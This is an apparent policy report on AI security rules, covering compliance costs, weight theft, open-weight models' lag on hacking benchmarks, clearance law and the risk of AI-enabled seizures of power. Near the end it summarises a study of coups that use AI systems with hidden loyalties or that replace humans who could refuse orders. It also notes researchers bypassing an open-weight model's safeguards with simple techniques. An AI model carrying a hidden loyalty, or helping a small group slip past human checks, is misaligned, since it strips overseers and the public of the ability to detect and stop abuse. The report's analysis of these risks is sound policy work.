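In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level of its contractor cybersecurity scheme would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years. The top level, which is meant to resist skilled state hackers, would cost a small company about $2.7 million to set up and $490,000 a year to maintain. It would cost a larger company about $21 million to set up and $4 million a year to maintain.

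Anthropic spends $25 million on computing roughly every six hours. A company with $5 million in annual revenue would have to spend more than 60% of it to reach the top level in the first year.

Much therefore depends on where a law sets its thresholds. RAND's illustrative version would place models in three tiers according to the number of calculations used to train them. The middle tier, with yearly audits, would run from 10²³ to 10²⁶ calculations. Denain and Wu's method gives a rough price for training runs at each end:

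Cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

These estimates assume that each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, achieves 25% of that speed and costs $2 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10²³ calculations needs about 112,000 chip-hours and costs about $225,000. A run of 10²⁶ costs about $225 million.

If a yearly audit cost $100,000, it would add 44% to the cost of the cheapest run in the middle tier and less than 0.05% to the cost of the most expensive. Such a rule would narrow the field mostly among developers whose models are far from the frontier and probably less dangerous. Starting the audits at 10²⁵ calculations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would exempt runs that cost less than about $22 million.

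### Security levels for model weights

The contractor scheme protects sensitive documents and ordinary office networks. Protecting model weights from a determined state is a harder problem, because they must remain usable on thousands of chips. RAND's earlier study of weight security defined five levels of protection according to the attacker each should stop:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate budget for one attack |
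|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A skilled professional working alone | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or a malicious insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

These are the attacker's costs, and nobody appears to have published a reliable price for defending against level 5 attacks. Such a price is hard to estimate partly because developers cannot yet buy everything they would need. Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work for companies that sell AI security services, list a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights among their top ten priorities, but someone still has to design and build it. Even RAND's legally required standards would aim for roughly levels 3 and 4.

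The largest cost might be slower research. Anthropic's computing bill is running at close to $40 billion a year. If strict isolation made its researchers' use of that computing power 5% less productive, the loss would be worth about $2 billion a year, far more than guards and audits are likely to cost. A smaller company would lose the same share of its output, so slower research would not necessarily favour large developers, though the fixed cost of a secure building would.

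Gekker and colleagues also want public investment in protections that companies cannot justify commercially. The effect on competition would depend on who could use the results. Secure hardware that any developer could buy would help newcomers meet a high standard, but funding a few chosen sites would increase the advantage of developers already working there.

### The defence industry after the Cold War

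People who fear that security policy will leave America with a handful of AI companies often point to the defence industry. According to a 2022 Pentagon review of competition, the number of aerospace and defence companies that hold major contracts directly with the government (prime contractors) has fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s.

US defense companies merged in the 1990s mainly because there was too little work for all of them, and security rules were not the main reason. Procurement spending fell by more than half in real terms between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. In 1993, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told executives at a Pentagon dinner, later nicknamed the "Last Supper", to expect many of their companies to disappear. The Pentagon encouraged mergers and let companies charge it for some of the costs of merging.

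The clearance system coexisted with dozens of large contractors for decades. President George H. W. Bush reorganised it in January 1993, creating the present industrial security programme. A researcher who only counted companies before and after that date could blame the programme for a collapse that budget cuts and mergers had caused. Researchers could easily make the same mistake about AI in 2026.

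The comparison with defence contractors is more useful as a warning about dependence on one customer. When companies earn most of their revenue from the Pentagon, its officials can greatly influence how many of them survive. Frontier AI developers still sell mostly to businesses and the public, and spending on AI is growing. Their position would become more like the contractors' if a national project bought most of the chips or the government restricted sales of the best models.

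Security rules may do more to explain why so few new companies replaced the old ones. The Government Accountability Office found that the number of small businesses with Pentagon contracts fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020, although the total value of their contracts rose. But these firms also faced larger, bundled contracts and slow purchasing, so the fall cannot be attributed to security rules alone.

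### Research on dangerous pathogens

A study of biology research comes closer to isolating the effect of security law. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress restricted research on "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could be used as weapons. The USA PATRIOT Act barred some people from handling them, including citizens of countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. A 2002 law required laboratories to register and the government to vet the people with access.

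In a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues (2010) compared publications on two of these agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, with publications on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes infections in hospitals but was not on the restricted list. They counted authors, newcomers, collaborations and papers per million dollars of US research funding.

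The field grew after 2002, as more researchers published papers, newcomers kept arriving and more organisations worked together. The study looked for signs that a few institutions had become gatekeepers and found none. But turnover among authors increased, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Some collaborations on anthrax between American and foreign scientists also shrank, while those on Ebola grew.

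The most striking change was in the funding needed for each paper, which rose roughly two- to fivefold. A programme that had produced ten papers per million dollars would now produce between two and five.

Security rules probably caused some of that increase, since laboratories had to pay for guards, records and background checks. But Congress also raised biodefence funding from tens of millions of dollars a year to more than a billion. Some of the new money went to building laboratories that would take years to produce papers, and some probably went to weaker projects. *Klebsiella* research had no similar rise in funding, so it is a better control for general changes in science than for the effects of a sudden increase in money.

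For AI, the study is good evidence that strict vetting need not reduce the number of researchers or institutions if the government spends enough to offset it. It is also a reason to measure what researchers achieve for their money, as well as how many there are. It is much weaker evidence about private developers, who do not publish their best work and would have to pay most of the extra cost themselves. The comparison with AI is also limited because pathogen laboratories do not need anything as expensive as a $38 billion data centre.

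### Who loses access because of security rules

The balance between cost and security differs greatly from one group to another.

| Group | Effect of cost | What security rules add | Likely main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| New developers | Shuts nearly all of them out of frontier training | Makes government work harder to win; could burden companies below the frontier | Cost |
| Academics | Shuts them out of frontier training | Can limit their use of the best models and what they publish | Cost for training; company or government rules for some research |
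| Independent safety testers | Modest, since testing is far cheaper than training | Can require clearances or keep test methods secret | Access |
| Foreign researchers | Little direct effect on whom a developer may hire | Excludes many from cleared work; export rules can exclude them from models and weights | Security and immigration rules |

New developers have the least reason to blame security policy for their absence from the frontier. The hypothetical start-up that waits 19 months for clearances would lose a government contract, but without clearance rules it would still lack the million chips it needs to train a frontier model. Academics also lack the computing power for such training, and public resources such as NAIRR are far too small to change that. Anthropic's ban on using Claude for certain cryptographic research does restrict academics beyond what cost does, because it takes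 away a tool they could afford.

For safety testers, access matters much more than money. A small team can examine a finished model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train, if the team can get access. Security rules are only one reason for refusing access, since developers also protect trade secrets and their reputations. But a classified test would exclude an expert without clearance, even if the developer had given permission.

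Foreign researchers are the clearest example of security rules narrowing the field more than cost already does, since the June order shut out Anthropic's foreign staff because of their nationality.

### Data that would separate security from cost

Researchers could estimate a rule's effect by comparing the people or companies it affects with similar ones it does not. Suppose foreign citizens made up 50% of new technical hires at frontier developers before June 2026 and 40% a year later. At large software companies outside the export order, the share fell from 50% to 46% over the same period. The general trend would then account for four percentage points of the fall at frontier developers, and the other six might be due to the new rules.

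Several kinds of records would make such comparisons possible:

- Hiring and departures at each developer, by citizenship and residence status, from at least two years before the June order.
- Applications for clearances, export licences and trusted-partner status, including refusals, withdrawals and waiting times.
- Spending on security, separated from computing and salaries, at companies of different sizes.
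- Companies that abandoned a frontier project or a government bid, with their reasons.
- Requests by outside testers for access to models, and the reasons for each refusal.

The pause in cryptography research affected code-breaking at a few companies but not most other AI-assisted mathematics. Researchers could therefore also estimate its effect by comparing output, staffing and departures in the two areas before and after October 2026. They would have to track individuals as well as fields, because if cryptographers moved to number theory, cryptography would shrink while the comparison group grew, and the pause would look more damaging than it was.

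A law with a published computing threshold would allow a similar comparison between developers just above and just below it, though some might deliberately stay below the threshold. If the threshold were classified, outsiders could not make that comparison. The government could still publish how many models it had reviewed, how many applicants it had refused and how long applicants had waited, without revealing the threshold.

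## Whether restriction keeps capabilities from rivals

By December 2026, anyone could download a model about as capable as the best one offered to the public three months earlier. The drawbacks of security rules are easier to accept if the rules keep dangerous capabilities from rivals for a useful length of time, and whether such a short lead is worth protecting depends on how capabilities spread and what the leader does with the time.

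### Four ways a capability spreads

A rival can steal a model's weights or learn the methods behind it. It can use stolen weights immediately, though running the model for many users still takes a lot of chips. A leaked method is useful only to someone who can train a model with it. A rival can also copy a model through its outputs, which is called distillation and requires only an account and many questions. The rival's researchers may also make the same discovery independently.

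| Route | Clearances and vetting | Site security | Access limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Keep out some risky insiders | The main defence | Reduce the number of people and machines that can copy the file |
| Leaking of methods | Help somewhat | Stops recording devices, but not memories | Help if staff know only their own part of the work |
| Copying through outputs | No effect | No effect | The main defence, though false accounts can get around it |
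| Independent discovery | No effect, or a harmful one if excluded researchers join rivals | No effect | Little effect, except for limits on chips |

Clearances and guarded buildings therefore deal with only the first two routes. If Chinese developers are catching up mainly through the other two, even perfect security at American sites would not prevent most of their gains.

### Documented cases

In the clearest case of theft, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while he was getting involved with technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, so he stole methods rather than model weights. His lawyers argued that the documents were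 hardly secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but such wide access is a good reason for tighter limits.

There is no verdict yet on the charges in the OpenAI recording case, or on those against a Russian accused of stalking staff at Palantir, a case Constantin mentions among recent espionage worries. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal discussion forum the year before and taken details of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems that held its models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said some OpenAI staff had been raising concerns about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. These warnings are evidence that defences were weak, but they don't show that anything was stolen.

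Model weights have leaked too, though not to spies as far as anyone knows. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks were possible because approved recipients had copies of the weights. A partner that can only send questions to a model on the developer's servers can't leak it this way.

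Nobody appears to have publicly documented a foreign state stealing a frontier model's weights. Gladstone AI's claims of much deeper penetration rest mainly on anonymous interviews. This leaves much doubt in both directions, because a skilled thief would try to leave no trace and a company might not announce a loss.

The largest accusations of copying involve rivals collecting a model's outputs to train their own. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic can see its own traffic but not how much the answers improved a rival's model.

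American developers later tightened their defences, and Chinese companies went about two months without a major new flagship. Some observers took this gap as proof that the Chinese models had depended on copying. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) treats Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October as a counterexample. Moonshot attributes the gains in its previous model, K3, to original changes in architecture. The American researcher Nathan Lambert likewise argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that the progress of Chinese labs is "really not a distillation story". Moonshot could have collected useful answers from American models before the defences improved, so the October release doesn't rule out copying, but it does make it hard to believe that copying explains everything.

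### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had most of the protections that people now propose for AI, including remote sites, censored mail, background checks and strict compartmentalisation. Most of its more than 100,000 workers did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Soviet intelligence still recruited several people inside the project.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an American machinist, supplied information separately, which helped the Soviets check one source against another. A rule admitting only American citizens would have excluded Fuchs but not Hall or Greenglass.

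Compartments were also weakest where the knowledge was most valuable. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, had persuaded the army to let the scientists there discuss the whole problem with one another because he thought they would solve it faster. He was probably right, but Fuchs attended the same discussions. A frontier developer faces a similar choice when it decides how many researchers may know about a new training method.

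The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American design, which implies that espionage saved roughly two or three years. In 1951, a congressional committee had estimated the saving at 18 months or more. Historians who think the saving was smaller argue that uranium supply limited the pace of the project, and that Soviet scientists had to repeat much of the work to check that the stolen information was genuine.

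If Holloway is right, the United States might have had the bomb to itself for six or seven years without espionage, instead of four. Secrecy partly worked, but the United States overestimated how long its lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. Fuchs did not confess until 1950, after the Soviet test, and prosecutors never charged Hall. If spies are inside an AI company today, the public may not find out until the lead is gone.

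### How far behind open-weight models are

The Soviet programme took four years to catch up, whereas people now measure the gap in AI in days. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on a common scale. For an open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score.

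On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day each day because no one published a better open model, which would have reduced it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag in hacking ability is longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index that combines many hacking tests into one score. They found in October that the best open-weight model on the index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had six to seven months before. The June version of the index drew on about fifteen benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Most of these test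 whether a model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a known flaw, and are less informative about whether it can find new flaws.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own tests to put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. No defenders tried to stop the attack, so success in this test does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

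By December, open models had caught up with a more dangerous generation of closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, five months after that model's release. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same.

All these figures depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests. The true lag in practical usefulness may therefore be longer than three months. Raschka notes, however, that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.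 A rival state could also have unpublished models, so the open-weight lag is a better guide to what criminals can get than to what the Chinese government has.

### What defenders can do in the time

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best test so far. Selected organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. About five months later, Z.ai had released a downloadable model that could also build complete exploits by itself. Fasano and colleagues, who work with Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

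Five months is within the normal range AISI had measured, so the restriction does not seem to have slowed Chinese developers much, if at all. Its benefit was giving defenders the model in April while attackers had to wait for a similar one. Access limits created this head start, and security around the weights kept theft from ending it early.

It is less certain how much the defenders gained. Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But companies were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already examined.

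Defenders also need time to repair the flaws they find. A hypothetical group of power companies with early access to a model might find 1,200 serious flaws and be able to repair 200 a month. With a six-month lead they would repair them all before attackers got an equivalent model, but with a three-month lead 600 would remain.

A published fix can help attackers because it shows where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A head start is worth less to defenders if they take weeks to distribute the fixes they write during it.

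The time defenders need varies enormously from one threat to another. The times in the table are rough.

| Threat | What defenders need to do | Time needed | Is six months enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a browser or cloud service | Write a fix and send it out automatically | Days or weeks | Usually |
| Flaw in hospital or factory equipment | Test the fix, then install it by hand or replace the machine | Months or years | Sometimes |
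| Break in widely used encryption | Replace it across many organisations | Years | No, though the most important systems could move first |
| New engineered virus | Identify it, then develop and make a vaccine | Almost a year for Covid-19 | No |

Biology is the hardest case because defenders can't immunise people against a virus they haven't seen. They could use six months to improve disease monitoring or DNA order screening, but people would still be vulnerable when the capability spread.

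Governments can waste a lead as well. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. In late October, Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) described a "Black October" of critical vulnerability disclosures and overstretched responders. He thought the strain might partly be a sign of defenders doing their job, but they were still finding critical flaws well after the head start had ended.

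### A short lead when progress is fast

Supporters of restriction can fairly reply that a three-month lead may be worth much more in the future than it was in the past. Kimi's 93-day lag in December amounted to 31 points on Raschka's index. If AI tools tripled the pace of research and the lag in days stayed the same, the capability gap would grow to about 93 points.

The lag could also lengthen, because a developer that uses its best unreleased model to design the next one gains an advantage that its followers can't download. A lead also gives the developer time to be cautious. If the lead consists entirely of the weights, one theft could end it at once, so faster progress strengthens the case for guarding them.

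The gap has shown little sign of growing so far. Closed models made some of their largest jumps in hacking ability in spring 2026, and AISI found much the same gap in December as in July. Private models could be pulling further ahead, though, without showing up in these comparisons.

The reply is also stronger for countries competing over military or economic power than for defenders of ordinary systems. Faster AI research will not make a hospital install updates three times as fast, although AI may help it write and test them. If progress speeds up but the lag stays at six months, the hospital has the same six months to prepare for a more capable attacker.

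When rivals catch up quickly, restrictions that delay research also do more harm. Limiting who can copy a file of weights takes little time from most researchers. But if a key researcher has to wait nine months for a clearance, the delay is three times as long as the three-month general lead that the clearance is meant to protect.

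## Whether those who grant access can be held to account

A researcher who waits nine months for a clearance may still be refused one. Her options then depend on which official refused her and under which power.

### What an applicant or company can challenge

In clearance cases, courts start from *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. The Navy had denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a worker at a submarine base, because of his criminal record and past drinking. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints. The Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether its judgement of Egan was right. The Court left such judgements to the executive branch "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

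Four months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court let a gay man whom the CIA had dismissed argue that the agency had violated his constitutional rights. Judges still disagree about whether they can hear a claim that officials revoked a clearance for an unconstitutional reason.

Most applicants therefore rely on appeals inside the government. An agency normally has to give written reasons, let the applicant see the unclassified evidence and let her reply with a lawyer's help. A contractor's employee can usually get a hearing before a Defense Department judge and then appeal to a board. These appeals correct ordinary mistakes reasonably well, such as an investigator confusing two people with the same name. They offer less protection against an order from the president, because everyone who hears them works for the executive branch.

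Courts may still require an agency to hear an appeal. In July 2026 a divided federal appeals court ruled that intelligence officers dismissed over their diversity work must be able to contest their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The government has asked the full court to review that decision, as Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row* reports.

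Other refusals come with different rights, and some come with none:

| Decision | Appeal inside the government | Court review |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a person a clearance | Written reasons, a reply and usually a hearing | Procedure, and perhaps constitutional claims |
| An export order like the one sent to Anthropic | To the head of BIS, who works for the secretary who signed it | Narrow, because export law exempts most such decisions from ordinary review |
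| Excluding a supplier as a security risk | A chance to respond, which officials can delay in an emergency | Yes, as in Anthropic's two cases |
| Finding a model above the NSA's threshold | None in the order | The order creates no right to sue |
| Refusing trusted-partner status | None in the order | The order creates no right to sue |
| Advising a company not to hire someone | None | Unlikely, since the applicant may never find out |

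A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model would have to dispute a test it may not be allowed to see. A 2014 D.C. Circuit ruling might help. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

But Ralls had lost property, and a developer in a voluntary scheme would struggle to prove a similar loss because it remains legally free to release its model. The developer might also learn little more from an unclassified summary than that its model scored too high. Its lawyers would need clearances, which the government also controls, to see the rest.

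### Clearances as leverage

Chris Krebs ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency during President Trump's first term and publicly rejected Trump's claims that fraud had decided the 2020 election. On 9 April 2025, Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and ordered an investigation of his time at the agency. The same memorandum suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked, until officials had reviewed whether they were "consistent with the national interest" (Zero Day, *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*, 2025).

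SentinelOne, which had fewer than ten other employees with clearances, promised to cooperate. Krebs resigned a week later to concentrate on fighting the investigation (Axios' *Ex-Trump cyber official leaves private sector role to fight DOJ probe* (2025)). He told colleagues "this is my fight, not the company's", according to The Record. The government does not appear to have published the outcome of the investigation or the clearance review.

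That spring, Trump also issued orders against several law firms with ties to his opponents. The orders suspended their lawyers' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms. The threat to clients may have been more serious than the loss of clearances. WilmerHale, one of the firms, said 21 of its 25 largest clients were government contractors and brought in 30% of its revenue, according to *Courts Grant TROs to Jenner & WilmerHale Against Trump Executive Orders*.

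Nine law firms made deals with the Trump administration that included nearly $1 billion in free legal work, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*. Perkins Coie sued instead. Ruling in its favor, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) observed that the deals seemed only to "forestall, rather than eliminate, the threat" of an executive order.

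These cases involved several kinds of pressure at once, so they do not isolate the effect of losing clearances. They do show that a company can be vulnerable even if few of its staff hold clearances. A frontier developer with a small classified business could survive losing it, much as Anthropic has survived its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. But under Arnold's plan, everyone working on high-risk models would need government clearance. Suspending those clearances would stop the company's main work, and an official could threaten this without mentioning the dispute that prompted the threat.

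### What the courts have decided

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey all won their cases against the executive orders targeting them. In *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that every court to consider such an order had permanently blocked it in full.

The government told the appeals court on 2 March 2026 that it would drop its appeals over the law firm executive orders, then changed its mind within a day. The court let the appeals continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. At the hearing on 14 May, a government lawyer said that courts could not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance even if the reason was race, religion or someone's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek (2026), *DOJ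 Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). He relied mainly on *Lee v. Garland*, a 2024 ruling by the same court that limited review of clearance decisions, according to The Texas Lawbook.

The clearance provisions are the part of the orders the government is most likely to revive, according to a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. According to the article, a ruling was expected within weeks, but the court does not appear to have issued one by early December.

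A separate case concerns only clearances. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and intelligence staff, lost his clearance through a presidential memorandum in 2025. In December the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) temporarily blocked the memorandum as it applied to him. It found he was likely to prove that the government had retaliated against him for his clients and had denied him the individual review that others receive. It did not decide whether he could be trusted with secrets. The government appealed in January 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* lists the case as ongoing.

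If the ruling stands, a cleared AI researcher could challenge a political punishment that skipped the normal process. The ruling would help her much less if officials followed every step and cited a plausible concern about her relatives abroad, because a court would have to question the security judgement.

Judges usually presume that the government acted properly, but they may have become more willing to examine officials' motives. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents the conduct that has led judges to stop presuming this of the Trump administration. Even so, doubting an official's honesty does not give a court any power it lacks under *Egan*.

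### Who might seize power

Gathering frontier AI at a few government-controlled sites could give officials far more influence than clearances give them over law firms. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, notes that people who seize power have always needed many helpers. They need soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and any of these people can refuse. Advanced AI could do enough of this work to make their refusal matter less.

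The paper describes three dangers. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust, including military ones. A small group could keep exclusive access to the AI that is best at planning or hacking.

If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 20, the chance that nobody exposes the plot rises to about 82%. Plotters would choose people they trusted, so the real chance could be even higher. Strict secrecy would add to the danger, because fewer people at the site would know what the AI was doing, and it could be a crime for them to tell anyone outside.

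The opposing argument is that private control is more dangerous. A president faces elections, courts and Congress, whereas a chief executive answers mainly to a board that may be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Aschenbrenner raises the same concern when he compares private control to a chief executive being in charge of the nuclear arsenal. The Forethought paper partly reflects this concern, since it includes company leaders as well as heads of state among the possible plotters.

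Which danger looks greater depends partly on how long competition lasts. If several developers stay within months of one another, each has some ability to expose or resist a rival that abuses its power. If one developer uses AI to speed up its research so much that the others fall far behind, a government may be the only body strong enough to stop it.

Whether those who grant access can be held to account also depends on how well the law restrains a government. The law-firm rulings are somewhat reassuring, but nine firms made deals instead of relying on the courts. The government also claims that its clearance decisions, which would determine who worked inside a national AI project, are beyond review.

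At present, a president who wanted to misuse a company's best models would need the company's cooperation, and a company executive who wanted to seize power would have to overcome the state. A project that merged the two could put those models and the country's armed forces under the same president. People who see the state as a check on companies tend to assume that the two would remain separate. The current checks are a reason to prefer a government that can stop a dangerous project but does not run it.

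### Rules written with the leading companies

Officials need the leading developers' knowledge to write workable rules, which gives those developers a chance to push for rules that burden their competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this purpose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft review framework, while many smaller developers could not find out what it contained.

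Suppose three large developers advise the government to review only models kept in a data centre with round-the-clock guards and a 30-person security team, both of which they already have. The rule might prevent theft, so the government could not tell from its wording alone whether they proposed it for security or to hurt their rivals. If they opposed a cheaper alternative that was just as secure, such as letting small companies share a guarded site, they would more likely be protecting their market.

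The evidence that AI companies have already captured the process is weak. The framework exempts open-weight models, which include some of their cheapest competitors, and Anthropic has proposed giving the government power to block its own releases. RUSI worries more about the government capturing the companies. Without a shared standard, each developer negotiates alone, so officials can more easily influence what it offers. Both kinds of capture could happen in the same deal if a developer gained early influence over the rules and officials gained a supplier that rarely refused them.

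### What each safeguard would have changed

Published criteria did not protect Krebs or the law firms, because the president bypassed the 13 public clearance guidelines. But in court, Zaid could still compare his treatment with the normal process. AI companies seeking trusted-partner status have no equivalent standard. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. An excluded power company could then point to a less important organisation that the government had admitted.

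Cleared congressional staff would have made little difference in Krebs's case, because Trump acted publicly and Congress already knew. They would be more useful in helping Congress review the NSA's threshold. Members of Congress can receive classified information without a clearance, but few could judge a hacking test without technical staff who had also seen it. Cleared staff could also have asked the Commerce Department for the evidence behind the June export order while Anthropic's models were still offline.

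Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can read secret files and compare how officials treated different companies. They might find, for example, that the NSA reviewed one developer in five days but kept another waiting 30 days without a technical reason. However, they can't overrule a president, who can also remove them, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025.

Outside auditors with clearances would have helped most in the June dispute. They could have tested Anthropic's claim that eight other models could exploit the same flaw, and examined any secret evidence that Fable was worse. They would have had nothing technical to check in the law-firm cases. Auditors would be less independent if the agency they were auditing could cancel their clearances, so a law should give that decision to someone outside the agency.

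Time limits would have forced the government to finish the SentinelOne review or restore the clearances. In a case like Anthropic's, a limit would matter only if it were short. The export controls lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit would have changed nothing, whereas a seven-day limit would have required officials to justify an extension while customers were still without the models. Officials could keep renewing an order unless someone independent had to approve each extension.

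Whistleblower protection already covers some of this. Federal law forbids agencies from revoking an employee's clearance to punish a lawful disclosure, and a panel of inspectors general can review complaints. California also protects some employees of frontier developers when they report catastrophic risks. Neither protection would have covered Zaid, because he was a lawyer for whistleblowers, not an employee who reported wrongdoing. An engineer who discovered a hidden loyalty in a classified model would need a cleared lawyer, an official outside the project who could receive the evidence, and protection from losing her clearance while that official investigated.

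Most of these safeguards would be stronger in a statute, because a president can rewrite or ignore a procedure that exists only in an executive order. The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President's Security Clearance Authority Affirmed* urges Congress to put the clearance system into law. It cites a bipartisan commission created in 1994, whose first recommendation was a statute on government secrecy. *Egan* does not rule this out, because the Court's reluctance to intervene applies only where Congress has not provided otherwise. Congress could let an independent panel review clearance decisions and require the government to prove its reasons when there is evidence of retaliation. A president might still argue that the Constitution gives him the final decision, but Spitzer (2026) disputes this in a brief to the appeals court.
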